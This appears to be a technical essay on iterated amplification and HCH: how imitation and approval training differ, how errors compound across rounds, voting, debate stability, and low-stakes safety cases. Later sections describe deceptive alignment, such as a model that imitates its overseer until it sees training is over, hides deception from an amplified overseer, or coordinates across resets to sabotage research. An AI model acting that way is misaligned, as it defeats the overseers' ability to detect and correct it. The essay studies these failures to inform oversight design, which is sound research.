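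After the reward is removed, correcting the model takes as many rounds of pure imitation as the question is deep. In the first of these rounds, H may still be consulting a model that outputs C, and that model then serves as M₀.

The reward can remain if HCH already maximises it. If H had rated A and B equally and C lower, the 70/30 mixture would have been optimal at every positive weight on imitation. Hubinger describes a more practical candidate. Developers train a separate agent by reinforcement and reward M for helping H predict what the agent and its environment will do, then discard the agent and keep M. If HCH could make those predictions perfectly, it would be optimal for both the imitation and prediction terms, so developers wouldn't need to phase out the prediction reward.

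Hubinger's *Synthesizing amplification and debate* (2020) takes the extra reward from a debate. Two copies of the amplified system argue over a question, and the amplified system also judges which side was more helpful. M learns from the debate's result and from an imitation term at the same time. The scheme becomes imitative amplification if every debate stops after the first argument, or if training anneals towards imitation.

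Shah objected that a human in the middle could change what the debate rewards. Suppose M advises a rock-paper-scissors player who dislikes paper and, when told to play it, plays rock a third of the time. For this person to play all three equally, M has to recommend paper 50% of the time, scissors 33% and rock 17%. But imitation trains M towards what the person actually plays, so M's share of paper would fall from 50% to 33%, then to 22%, and eventually to nothing, leaving rock at 67% and scissors at 33%. An opponent who always played paper would then win two games out of three. Hubinger replied that he mostly wanted the process to end at amplification, so he was not very worried about the debate having a slightly different equilibrium.

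Developers might also finish training an HCH imitator before using it to judge debates or reward another agent. In the limit, the agent would give the argument that wins a debate judged by HCH, or the answer HCH rates highest, and HCH would not necessarily give either answer itself. This is close to the version Christiano preferred to max-HCH, with the imitator supplying the scores because nobody can collect them from HCH. But the agent would be optimising the imitator's scores, so it would tend to find answers the imitator overrates.

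### Why Christiano and Ought moved towards approval

People who worked on amplification came to favour approval, even though it leads to a tree that is hard to describe, partly because judging is often easier than producing. Finding a round trip through a network that visits every point exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* draws on problems like this to argue that a user with limited time could supervise agents on tasks the user could never perform. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike argues that the same holds for academic research, including alignment research.

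Training a model for approval can also produce ideas that no human would have had. HCH contains only what its humans write, so it won't solve a problem that needs an insight none of them could reach. A model trained for approval could propose the insight, and H would only have to recognise it. Hubinger grants this advantage, but notes that the same freedom lets a model produce convincing ideas that turn out to be useless. If the flaws take a long time to show, approval-based training will look better than it is.

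Christiano's main reason was that real models can't imitate exactly. In *Against mimicry* he imagines a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. The robot can knock the blocks over just as the person does, but it needs ten seconds to stack them. By several natural measures, its best imitation is to knock them over every time, because that matches the person 5% of the time and stacking slowly never does. Having the person rate the robot's attempts avoids this, because the person can score slow success above failure.

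Amplification makes the mismatch worse, because H using a good model may write answers far beyond what M can reproduce in one step. Dai, summarising an email discussion, reported this as Christiano's big problem with the imitative version. Christiano also thought that every approach, including imitation, would need some way for the overseer to understand what the model was doing, so he saw little benefit in avoiding reinforcement learning.

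Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child. Christiano's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* develops a similar idea as a game in which Hugh performs the task while trying to look like the AI, the AI tries to look like Hugh, and a third player tries to tell them apart. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then copy a successful attempt. If this worked in every round, the limit would be HCH for a human who answers in ways the model can manage. That human might be much less capable, since the method only covers what Hugh and the AI can do in the same way. It wouldn't cover movement, for example, if Hugh could only walk and the AI could only crawl.

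Ought, a non-profit that ran experiments on splitting up open-ended questions, made the same change in March 2019. Its participants had been breaking tasks into parts, for example to list all the nouns in a sentence. They now broke up the evaluation instead, and decided which of two proposed lists was better. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons:

- Where experts or trained models can already produce good answers, there is no need to rebuild those answers from small steps.
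- Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.
- Interesting tasks needed extremely large trees. Ought could have experts summarise whole branches and let adversaries choose which ones to open, but that was already close to splitting up the evaluation.
- A demonstration alone doesn't define which of two imperfect imitations is better, whereas an evaluation does.

The change did not eliminate large trees. One evaluation ran for more than two months and used 195 assignments without reaching an answer. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably, and Ought expected deployed systems to combine both approaches. Saunders likewise wanted to use imitation wherever possible and fall back on approval when necessary, though he worried that many problems would need an approval-maximising search anyway.

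The AI-assisted feedback methods of 2025 and 2026 mostly resemble the approval tree or its reward-modelling version. Typically, a model produces an answer, AI critics or debaters help a judge assess it, and the judgement can serve as a reward. Many studies use only one level of help, and some measure only the judge's accuracy. If developers repeated the process, with each new model helping to judge the next, it would approach a tree of humans and reward-seeking models. Results from these methods therefore provide little evidence about whether imitation reaches HCH.

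| Scheme | Training signal | Limit | Is it HCH? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitative amplification | Closeness to H's answer | Tree of humans | Yes, if every chain ends |
| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | Bets on H's answer | Tree of humans, if the estimates are exact | Only if they are exact and every chain ends |
| Approval-based amplification (max-HCH) | H's rating | Humans interleaved with approval-maximising models | No |
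| Recursive reward modelling | Reward learned from H's assisted feedback | The same tree, with reward modelling in place of approval | No |
| Inferred reward, used to match H | A score that separates M from H | Tree of humans, if the match is exact | Only if the match is exact and every chain ends |
| Inferred reward, optimised for its own sake | A guess at what H wants | Humans interleaved with models that optimise the guess | No |
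| Approval as distance from H's own answer | H's rating of how close M came | Tree of H's closest or most common answers | Only if H's answers are not random and M's answer doesn't sway the rating |
| Imitation plus another reward | Both signals | Depends on the final weights | If training ends on imitation, or HCH already maximises the reward |
| HCH imitator as judge or reward | The imitator's verdicts | What HCH rates highest, if the imitator is exact | No |

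## Errors on the questions the model is trained on

In practice, each new model differs a little from the amplified system it imitates, and H then uses that model's slightly wrong replies to produce the next round's training data. M's distance to HCH can therefore grow much larger than the error from any single round. How much larger depends mainly on how much one wrong reply changes H's answer.

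Assume for now that the training distribution D covers every question H might ask, including the strange ones H asks after a bad reply. (Questions outside D cause separate problems.)

### How one round's error reaches the next

Let ε be the per-round error, meaning the chance that a new model's answer differs from the amplified system's, on whichever question is worst. Let eₙ be the chance that Mₙ's answer differs from HCH's, again on the worst question. Mₙ₊₁ can depart from HCH in two ways:

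- It fails to copy H's answer. The chance of this is at most ε.
- It copies H's answer correctly, but H was already wrong because Mₙ gave a reply that HCH would not have given. The chance of this is at most L·eₙ, where L measures how strongly H's answer depends on the model's replies.

Adding the two gives

eₙ₊₁ ≤ ε + L·eₙ.

If H asks two subquestions and a wrong reply to either one makes the answer wrong, L is 2. If H also notices and corrects 60% of the wrong replies, L falls to 0.8. If H ignores the model, L is 0.

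Applying the inequality n times gives

eₙ ≤ ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹) + Lⁿe₀.

When L is below 1, the sum in brackets never exceeds 1/(1 − L) and the last term shrinks to zero, so the limit is at most ε/(1 − L). If ε is 1% and L is 0.8, that is 5%. When L is exactly 1, the bound rises by ε every round. When L is 2, the sum in brackets roughly doubles every round and reaches 127 after seven.

The last term disappears if every chain of subquestions ends, even if L is above 1 and M₀ is wrong about nearly everything. H answers depth-1 questions without help, so the error there is at most ε no matter how bad M₀ was. At depth 2 it is at most ε + Lε, and the bound grows in the same way at each further depth. Finite depth therefore removes the errors M₀ started with, but training keeps adding errors, which an L below 1 limits. Perfect imitation adds no errors, so it needs only finite depth and can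 reach HCH even when L is 2.

### The same condition in performative prediction

The requirement that L be below 1 closely resembles the convergence condition for repeated retraining. Let s measure how far the data move when the model's parameters move, β how abruptly the gradient of the loss can change, and γ how strongly the loss curves. *Performative Prediction* proves that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most sβ/γ. If sβ/γ is below 1, retraining converges to a single stable model, and the distance to that model shrinks geometrically. The paper also gives examples where sβ/γ is 1 or more and retraining never converges.

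The paper also has a counterpart to ε/(1 − L). It proves that when each round uses a finite sample and s is below half of γ/β, the models enter a small region around the stable point and stay there. They need not get any closer, because each new sample adds new noise. The sample size in the theorem grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, so it isn't much of a guide to how many answers H would have to write. The paper also measures distances between parameters, whereas L concerns answers.

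Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the condition by using a random mixture of the models from all rounds instead of a single final model. They prove that this mixture is close to stable however strongly the data respond to the model, as long as the learning method does nearly as well over time as the best fixed model would have done. Finding a single stable model once the factor exceeds 1 is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. But stability is a weaker property than closeness to HCH, since every model is stable when H repeats the model's answers.

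### The 64-number example with errors

Suppose that in the 64-number example each model introduces an error in 1% of its sums, in addition to any it inherits, and that all these errors are independent. M₇ answers in one step, but its answer is right only if there were no errors on any of the 127 questions in the equivalent tree. The chance of that is 0.99¹²⁷, or about 28%. If each model introduced errors in 0.1% of its sums, the chance would be about 88%. For M₇ to get the total right 99% of the time, that rate would have to be about 0.008%, or one sum in 12,600.

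If H instead sets one number aside and asks for the sum of the others, L is 1 and the chain has only 64 questions:

| Per-round error | Accuracy when H halves the list | Accuracy when H sets one number aside |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28% | 53% |
| 0.1% | 88% | 94% |
| 0.01% | 98.7% | 99.4% |

Setting numbers aside is more accurate but takes 64 rounds instead of 7. So a shallow tree saves training time without necessarily reducing errors.

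Training runs usually report an average error over D, which can be much lower than the error on the questions that matter most. Suppose D draws lists of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 numbers equally often, and the average per-round error is 1%. If all the errors fell on lists of one number, the error rate on those lists would be 7%. They make up 64 of the 127 questions in the tree for a list of 64, so accuracy on that list would drop from 28% to about 1%.

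These figures assume that M₇ reproduces the mix of right and wrong sums in its training data. If M₇ always gave the most likely sum, it could do better than the H it learned from, because the right sum would turn up 28% of the time and each wrong sum much less often. M₇ would then imitate Amp(M₆) less accurately but be closer to HCH. Giving the most likely sum only helps with mistakes that vary from one occasion to the next.

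### Asking three times

H can filter out varying mistakes directly by asking each subquestion three times and taking the majority answer. If each reply is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 3e² when e is small. H needs two correct subanswers, so the recurrence becomes

e ≈ ε + 6e².

With ε at 1%, the error starts at 1%, rises to 1.06%, and then stays near 1.07% at all greater depths. M₇ is then right about 99% of the time instead of 28%. H makes six calls per question instead of two. Distillation keeps H's calls at six. Without it, the calls would multiply at every level, and a list of 64 would need a tree of 55,987 questions.

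The equation has a solution only if ε is at most 1/24, or about 4% (about 4.7% without the approximation). Above that, errors arrive faster than voting removes them. John von Neumann found a similar limit for computers built from unreliable parts. William Evans and Leonard Schulman (2003) explain that a gate that takes the majority of three inputs can be more reliable than its inputs only if the gate itself fails less than one time in six. H's limit is lower because H needs two majorities to be correct, and two mistakes in a sum rarely cancel.

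Voting also increases the error rate on hard questions. If M gets a subquestion wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time.

### When the copies share their mistakes

The three replies come from one model, so they are unlikely to be independent. If M always gives the same answer to the same question, asking three times is no better than asking once. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026) derives the exact error of a three-way vote when each question has its own chance of error. If the voters are always right on some questions and always wrong on the rest, the vote is wrong exactly as often as a single voter.

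To see what happens in between, suppose that some share of M's mistakes hit all three copies together and the rest strike each copy separately. Voting removes most of the separate mistakes but none of the shared ones. For small errors, L is then twice the shared share, so it drops below 1 only if fewer than half of the mistakes are shared. With a per-round error of 1%, the recurrence gives:

| Share of mistakes common to all three copies | Error on 64 numbers | Error on 1,024 numbers |
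|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 50% | 8% | 17% |
| 100% | 72% | Nearly 100% |

Adding voters doesn't solve this. A formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that if the correlation between any two voters is 0.2, the average of any number of votes varies at least as much as the average of five independent votes. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) likewise finds that positive correlation leaves some error in even a very large committee.

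Even different models share many mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when different companies had built them. The 60% figure differs from the shared share in the table because it leaves out how often two models are wrong together. Agreement on wrong answers still matters for H, who could at least tell that something was off if three wrong answers differed.

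In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so on about 14% of the questions the vote missed a right answer that some model had given. Some of the shortfall may come from letting weaker models vote. Three copies of one model probably have more in common than 15 different models do. H could try to make the copies' mistakes less alike by splitting the question differently each time, for example by asking for the sums of the odd-numbered and even-numbered entries instead of the two halves.

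### Reliability amplification

Christiano noticed early on that amplification can make failures more likely. If H relies on ten copies of M and each has a 1% chance of doing something bad, the whole system has roughly a 10% chance, and repeating this brings even a tiny initial failure rate close to 100%. He called the task of combining copies so that the group fails less often than its members "reliability amplification". In his proposal, three copies discuss a question, each suggests an action, and they vote on which suggestions they approve of.

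His reason for hope has the same form as ε + 6e². Building a more capable system out of several copies multiplies the failure rate by some constant, while a good vote roughly squares it. If the rate starts small enough, squaring lowers it by more than the multiplication raises it. But the discussion takes time away from the question, which makes each copy less capable, so delegating has to add more ability than the discussion takes away.

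Correct copies automatically agree on a sum, because it has one right answer, but many of the questions people want to use amplification for have lots of acceptable answers. Christiano gives an example with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks at random. If the copies with good answers can't recognise one another's answers as good, no vote can bring the failure rate below 1%. He also assumes that the copies have similar abilities, because one very capable bad copy could persuade the other two of almost anything.

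Christiano was more concerned with bad intentions than with calculation errors. In *universality and security amplification* he imagines that on one day in a million a copy of himself feels an irresistible urge to destroy the world. A large group of copies would probably keep that copy in check, and might fail only one day in a billion. He contrasts these chance lapses with situations that themselves cause failure (the bottom row of the table above). For example, a persuasive but harmful text could affect every copy who reads it. He treats such situations as a separate problem, called security amplification.

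### How stable an argument has to be

A recent form of debate between AI systems has the same difficulty and makes the dependence on L explicit. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and a second AI, the estimator, gives each subclaim a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability looks wrong, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach a claim small enough for a human to check.

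For an honest prover to be sure of winning, the argument has to be ρ-stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most e. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρe, however the mistakes are correlated. So ρ is a version of L that holds in the worst case. (An earlier version of the definition used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem that three of the authors found and fixed.)

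Their example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, overturning a quarter of those means they are no longer a majority. When that quarter is picked at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of being overturned, but the conclusion is reversed every time, so ρ is 4.

By the same reasoning, H's vote can be wrong more often than a single answer from M. Suppose that whenever M makes a mistake, exactly two of the three copies are wrong, and which two is random. If each copy is wrong 1% of the time, the vote is wrong 1.5% of the time.

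Depth is a problem in debate too, because the honest prover's guaranteed payoff is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the depth of the argument. With d at 7, that is 1/256 if ρ is 2 and 1/65,536 if ρ is 4, so training would have to pick out a very small signal. The protocol does have one protection that imitative amplification lacks. If an argument is unstable, the estimator can give its subclaims low probabilities, and the prover loses on average. This keeps false claims from getting through, though it also rejects some true ones. H has no such default, and an H who doesn't notice that an answer rests on unreliable replies will write it down like any other.

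### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Researchers who train robots and self-driving cars by imitation have long worried about errors that build on one another. A car that copies a human driver may drift slightly towards the kerb, reach a position the human was never in, and drift further. The classic analysis, by Ross and Bagnell (2010), covers a task with T steps, each worth up to one point. An early slip can lose all the remaining points, so with a slip rate of ε per step, the total loss can be about εT². With a slip rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the loss can be as high as about 10 points out of 100.

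DAgger, a 2011 method, lets the learner act and has the expert say what to do in each situation the learner reaches. This helps when the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes. If no single mistake loses more than two points, the loss in the same example falls to about 0.2 points. But DAgger's guarantee is no better than the older one if a single mistake can lose all the remaining points.

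Imitative amplification collects data much as DAgger does. H works with the current M's replies, including the bad ones, so M is trained on how H reacts to them. L is small for a task where H can recover from a bad reply. But unlike DAgger's expert, who is equally good in every round, H gives worse answers when M's replies get worse.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that errors don't have to compound, even without DAgger. They studied learners trained with log loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave to the expert's action. Their bound on how far the learner's reward falls short of the expert's doesn't grow with the number of steps, provided that the total reward stays within a fixed range, the model can represent the expert exactly, and it uses the same parameters at every step. In their tests on a simulated walking robot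 and an Atari game, longer tasks didn't make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

For amplification, this removes one source of error growth, since a long answer from H need not be harder to copy than a short one. It does not reduce the other source, L, because a perfect copy of Amp(Mₙ) also copies any mistakes that Mₙ introduced into H's answer.

The good news also depends on M being able to represent what it imitates. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when it can't, such as when a weak student learns from a strong teacher. They constructed cases where some version of the student comes close to the teacher at any length, but training with log loss picks a version whose error grows with the length of the answer. Changing the loss can limit this growth, but with any method that adds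 up a separate loss for each word or step, the error can still grow in proportion to length. Other methods avoid the growth in principle, but the paper shows that under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can do much better in general.

### When H outgrows the model

Amplification is designed to make the teacher stronger than the student. Once H's answers are beyond what a network of M's size can produce in one step, ε has a floor that more data and longer training can't lower. M will then imitate H imperfectly, and the training loss determines what kind of errors it makes.

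Suppose M can reliably sum lists of up to 16 numbers and training has moved on to lists of 64. H's answer is 3,204. M can't compute the sum, but it can predict that the answer has four digits and starts with a 3, so it outputs 3,187. This looks right and by most measures is close to H's answer, but it is useless to anyone who needs the exact total. "Don't know" would be more useful, since the next H would pass it up the tree as a warning. But H didn't write "don't know", so imitating H doesn't train M to write it.

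M may likewise learn the layout, vocabulary and confident tone of a proof or a security review long before it can do the reasoning. In a comment on Hubinger's 2020 post on imitative amplification, Dai reported Christiano's worry that in such cases, getting as close as possible to HCH wouldn't give good results without "a rather sophisticated notion" of closeness.

Christiano's block-stacking robot had the same problem, since its closest imitation was to knock the blocks over. He also argued that predicting an answer piece by piece can make the problem worse, because a model that could solve a task in its own way must instead work out how H would continue after writing the first half of a solution.

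Some measures of closeness do carry guarantees. Rohatgi and colleagues use Hellinger distance, which compares the probabilities that two systems give to whole answers. For any score between 0 and 1, M's average is below its target's by at most that distance, so when the distance is small, M scores nearly as well as its target on accuracy, honesty or anything else one might measure this way. But even at a distance of 0.01, M could give harmful answers to about 1 in 10,000 questions, or 100 in a million, when its target never would.

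Log loss penalizes M far more for never giving an answer that H sometimes gives than for sometimes giving an answer that H never gives. In the notation of Oesterheld and colleagues, the expected score is the sum of q·log p over all answers, where q is the probability that H gives an answer and p is the probability that M does. If H never gives an answer, q is zero and that answer adds nothing to the sum, so giving it lowers M's score only by leaving less probability for the answers H does give. If H sometimes gives an answer and M never does, the penalty is infinite because log p goes to minus infinity as p goes to zero.

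In the earlier example, H writes A 70% of the time and B 30%, and never writes the persuasive falsehood C. If M is too limited to tell B from C, it must give both the same probability. Log loss is then lowest when M outputs A 70% of the time, B 15% and C 15%. If there are nine falsehoods that M can't tell from B, the M with the lowest log loss outputs B 3% of the time and falsehoods 27%. A model that always output A would never output anything H wouldn't write, but its log loss would be infinite because it gives B zero probability.

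Reversing the measure, so that it averages over M's answers rather than H's, would instead lead M to drop B and always say A. M would lose some of H's range but avoid the falsehoods. Perfect imitation minimises both measures, so the choice between them matters only when M imitates H imperfectly. The reversed measure is hard to get data for, because it requires knowing how likely H would have been to write each of M's answers, and a record of what H did write doesn't contain that. Someone would have to show M's answers to H and ask, which brings back the risk that those answers persuade H.

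## Errors on questions the model was not trained on

The recurrence eₙ₊₁ ≤ ε + L·eₙ needs an ε that holds on every question H might ask. Training measures only the average error over D. If D never produces a question, M's answer to it has no effect on the training loss, so two models can both reach a perfect loss and answer that question in opposite ways. If D produces a question very rarely, M's answer to it has almost no effect on the loss.

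### Rare in training, common in use

Suppose M's average error over D is 0.1%, and one question in 10,000 asks for a conversion between medieval units of weight. M could get every conversion wrong, and these mistakes would account for only a tenth of its average error. But H chooses subquestions to suit its task rather than drawing them from D. If H is working on the history of the wool trade and one subquestion in ten is a conversion, a tenth of the subanswers would be wrong.

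The damage depends on how much more often H asks a question than D produces it. Let R be the largest value of this ratio over all the questions D can produce, and let u be the share of H's subquestions that D never produces. Then

error on H's subquestions ≤ R × (average error on D) + u.

Each mistake counts at most R times as much on H's subquestions as on D, and u allows for M being wrong about everything D leaves out. Conversions are 1,000 times as common among H's subquestions as in D, so the bound is 1,000 × 0.1%, or 100%, which guarantees nothing. A guarantee that 99% of the subanswers are right would require an average error on D of 0.001% or less.

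*A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (Germain, Habrard and colleagues, 2015) proved a family of bounds like this for models trained on one set of data and used on another, such as a spam filter moved to a new user's mailbox. One version uses the root mean square of the ratio instead of its largest value, and multiplies it by the square root of the error. For the conversions this gives about 32%, which is closer to the true figure of 10%.

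That version can also help when the ratio has no largest value, as long as H rarely asks very unusual questions. Even very simple distributions can have an unbounded ratio. In an example adapted from *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025), x is a question's difficulty, with density e⁻ˣ for training questions and x·e⁻ˣ for H's subquestions. The ratio is then x, which grows without limit, but its root mean square is only about 1.4, so an average error of 0.1% on D still guarantees an error below 4.5% on H's subquestions.

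### Subquestions missing from D

In their 2018 experiments, Christiano and colleagues could use the D they had without changing it. For realistic tasks, they expected to start from the questions people care about, and they left it to the system's designer to build a D that also covers the questions H asks while answering those. The designer can't simply include every question, because D also determines how M divides its limited capacity.

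A gap in D can stop M from learning without raising the loss. In the 64-number example, if D contains only lists of 64 numbers, H gets "don't know" for both halves and writes "don't know". M₀ already gave that answer, so training doesn't change M, and the same thing happens in every later round. M never learns to add, even though its answers match H's perfectly.

A partial gap can do nearly as much harm. Suppose lists of 8 make up one question in 10,000, lists of 1, 2, 4, 16, 32 and 64 share the rest equally, and M fails to learn lists of 8. M keeps answering "don't know" to those, so H writes "don't know" for lists of 16, and M copies H correctly. The same happens for lists of 32 and 64. M then differs from HCH on about half of the questions in D, yet the training error is only 0.01%, because the loss compares M with H, whose own answers already contain the failure.

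M might generalise from lists of 4 to lists of 8 without any examples of lists of 8. Whether it does depends on the network and the details of training, since the loss is the same either way. The designer can record H's subquestions and add them to D. If D starts with lists of 64, the first addition brings in lists of 32, and the sixth brings in lists of one number. If H is less predictable, the designer has to keep adding subquestions throughout training, because new replies from M lead H to ask new ones.

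### Errors that training never visits

Even if D can produce every subquestion, it may never produce the one that matters. In a security review of a large program, for example, H might split each question in two, 20 times over, giving just over a million questions at the bottom of the tree. Suppose one of them is about the only line of code with a flaw. If M misses the flaw, each copy of H above passes the mistake on, and the final answer is that the program is safe. A random path down the tree reaches that line about once in a million tries, so H will probably never get the chance to correct M.

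This is one of the main arguments for debate. A debater who knows where the flaw is can steer the argument to it in 20 choices, and reinforcement learning rewards debaters for doing so. Plain imitative amplification doesn't reward anyone for finding M's mistakes. Debate has this advantage only if the debater can find the flaw. A designer could get a similar effect in amplification by training on questions where several copies of M disagree, but that would miss the mistakes the copies share.

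### Models that match HCH for other reasons

The errors so far occur because M fails to predict H's answer. A model could also predict H's answer correctly and give it only because doing so serves some other goal. For example, a model that is trying to reach deployment unchanged might answer as H would until a question gives it convincing evidence that training is over, and then pursue its own goal. AI safety researchers call this deceptive alignment. The other goal doesn't have to be hostile or even long-term. A model might have learned to give whatever answer people find reassuring, which happened to be H's answer on every training question.

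An honest imitator and a deceptive one can have exactly the same loss on the training distribution D but behave differently outside it. Unlike ordinary mistakes, which are scattered, a deceptive model's deviations could be concentrated on the questions where they do the most damage. Three copies of the model might all deviate on the same questions, so a majority vote would offer little protection.

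Hubinger accepts that the dataset would have to keep growing for training to reach HCH, and he treats the gap that any finite dataset leaves as an inner alignment problem. Two training methods with the same limit can produce quite different models from finite data, so a proof about the limit is not enough to choose between the methods.

### Using the amplified system as an overseer

Hubinger describes two ways to close the gap, and both rely on Amp(M), which is stronger than H alone. In intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M every time the trainer updates the model that H consults. It looks for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour by attacking M with difficult inputs and examining its internal workings. Amp(M) is then always at least as strong as any system M has learned to imitate.

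Hubinger also points out how this could fail. M can become stronger than the systems it imitates if it compresses their work, which it must do for the method to be competitive. Even a stronger overseer may miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it. And each inspection follows a period of training, during which M may have become deceptive and begun to hide it. He suggests checking for myopia instead, since a myopic model has no reason to deceive anyone, and myopia might be easier to verify than the absence of deception.

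The alternative is relaxed adversarial training, in which Amp(M) estimates how likely M is to do something catastrophic, and the trainer pushes that estimate down while training M to imitate Amp(M). This steers M away from deception from the start. However, M may learn to satisfy the overseer without becoming any safer, for instance by making its internal workings harder to read. The method could also require much more of the overseer's time. The limit remains HCH only if some model can imitate HCH perfectly and the amplified overseer judges that model not to be catastrophic.

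Any search for failures runs into diminishing returns. If the first failure takes two seconds to find and each new one takes twice as long as the last, a year of searching finds 23 failures and ten years finds 27. The model's users may well come across the 28th, because together they will ask far more varied questions than the overseer did.

### One answer in a million

If M gives a catastrophic answer to one question in a million, this adds 0.0001% to its average error, which is too little to detect during training. Over a billion queries, M would give about a thousand catastrophic answers. A safety test with 1,000 questions has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, and a tester would need about three million harmless answers in a row to be 95% sure that the rate was below one in a million. A true average-case guarantee can therefore be useless to someone who needs a worst-case guarantee.

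In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used small tests to forecast how models would behave across many more queries. They measured the probability that each query would produce a harmful answer, rather than checking a single answer. This probability is often small but not zero even when the model nearly always refuses. They fitted a curve to the ten highest probabilities in the test set and extended it to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were too low about a third of the time.

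The method assumes that the test queries and the later queries come from the same distribution, so it can help with questions that D rarely produces but not with questions that D leaves out. If a deceptive model misbehaves only after a signal that never appears in testing, its probability of misbehaving could be near zero on every test query, and the curve would not reveal the problem.

### When no single mistake matters much

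Christiano's *Low-stakes alignment* (2021) describes a condition under which developers don't need worst-case guarantees. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of the system's decisions. Developers can then keep retraining the model on the questions that come up, and don't have to anticipate the difficult ones. When the questions change, the model does badly for a while and then adapts. In the wool-trade example, H would start answering conversion questions for the training set soon after they became common, and M would learn to answer them.

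Let ρ be the largest loss a single decision can cause, k the delay before the model has trained on recent decisions, and T the total number of decisions. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with an aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. If the constant is 1, ρ is 1 and k is 100, the total loss over a million decisions is at most 100,000 units, an average of 0.1 per decision. Over a hundred million decisions, it is at most a million units, an average of 0.01. The bound on the average loss keeps shrinking because √T grows more slowly than T. But if one decision can cause a loss of ten million units, the bound is too large to be useful.

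The derivation adds up the loss from each decision, assuming that the system behaves well from then on, and applies a standard theorem about learning from a stream of data. That theorem requires the loss to be convex, which roughly means bowl-shaped, with no separate dips where learning can get stuck. The loss for neural networks isn't convex. Christiano expects a similar bound to hold for them anyway, and said he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

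The condition also doesn't settle which objective to train on. Retraining M towards H's answers corrects M where it departs from Amp(M), but doesn't correct the mistakes of Amp(M) itself. Disaster is still possible when the condition holds. Christiano describes a world with many safeguards, where every big change has to happen in thousands of small pieces, and things still go wrong because people can't understand what any of the pieces is doing.

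The UK AI Security Institute has built on this condition in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch is for a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research in an offline datacentre. The agent works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. Debates assess every action the agent takes, and the developers retrain it every k steps to try to keep its error rate below some level ε. The company uses the agent's paper only if it also passes a separate check in each of several debates.

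To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error does as much harm as possible. They argue that sabotaging the research would take more bad actions than the agent can carry out. For example, if the agent takes 10,000 actions with an error rate of 0.1%, about 10 of them will be bad. Ten would be enough if sabotage takes 5 bad actions, but probably not if it takes 50. The argument fails if the agent can coordinate with earlier or later runs despite the resets, or if retraining makes it capable enough to do the same damage in fewer actions.

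Their version of the bound is ρk√T + ρε′T, where ε′ is the error rate that remains after debate training. The second term is new, and appears because the training signal is no longer perfect. It grows in proportion to T, so retraining never averages it away. With k at 100 and ε′ at 0.1%, it overtakes the first term after ten billion decisions. For imitative amplification, the corresponding term would come from H's mistakes, including those caused by M.

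Two of the sketch's four main claims don't hold in high-stakes settings. Developers can no longer wait for errors and train them away, and a small number of errors is no longer acceptable. Buhl and colleagues concede that the most dangerous superhuman systems probably won't be low-stakes. They hope to run similar checks on many candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they don't think current techniques can support a strong safety argument even in the low-stakes case.

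### Are imperfect imitations of people dangerous?

Yudkowsky has long argued that the gap between a person and an imitation of that person could be fatal. A reader, Eli, summarised his 2018 objection to Christiano as a dilemma. Imitating a human very exactly is so hard that it would take enormous computing power and a system that is already superintelligent. Inexact imitations either wouldn't be very intelligent or might do all sorts of unsafe things besides imitating the human.

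Part of Yudkowsky's reasoning is that he expects gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, to leave "weird squiggles" in what a model learns, meaning inputs that look ordinary but produce behaviour nobody intended. A system that searches hard for ways to reach a goal will generate unusual inputs, so it will encounter the squiggles more often than it did in training. In the terms used above, he expects R to be very large for the tasks that matter most. Christiano replied that developers can find many such problems in smaller systems first, and that a method that works might keep working as models grow. He put the chance that alignment scales this well at more than one in three, and took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it doesn't.

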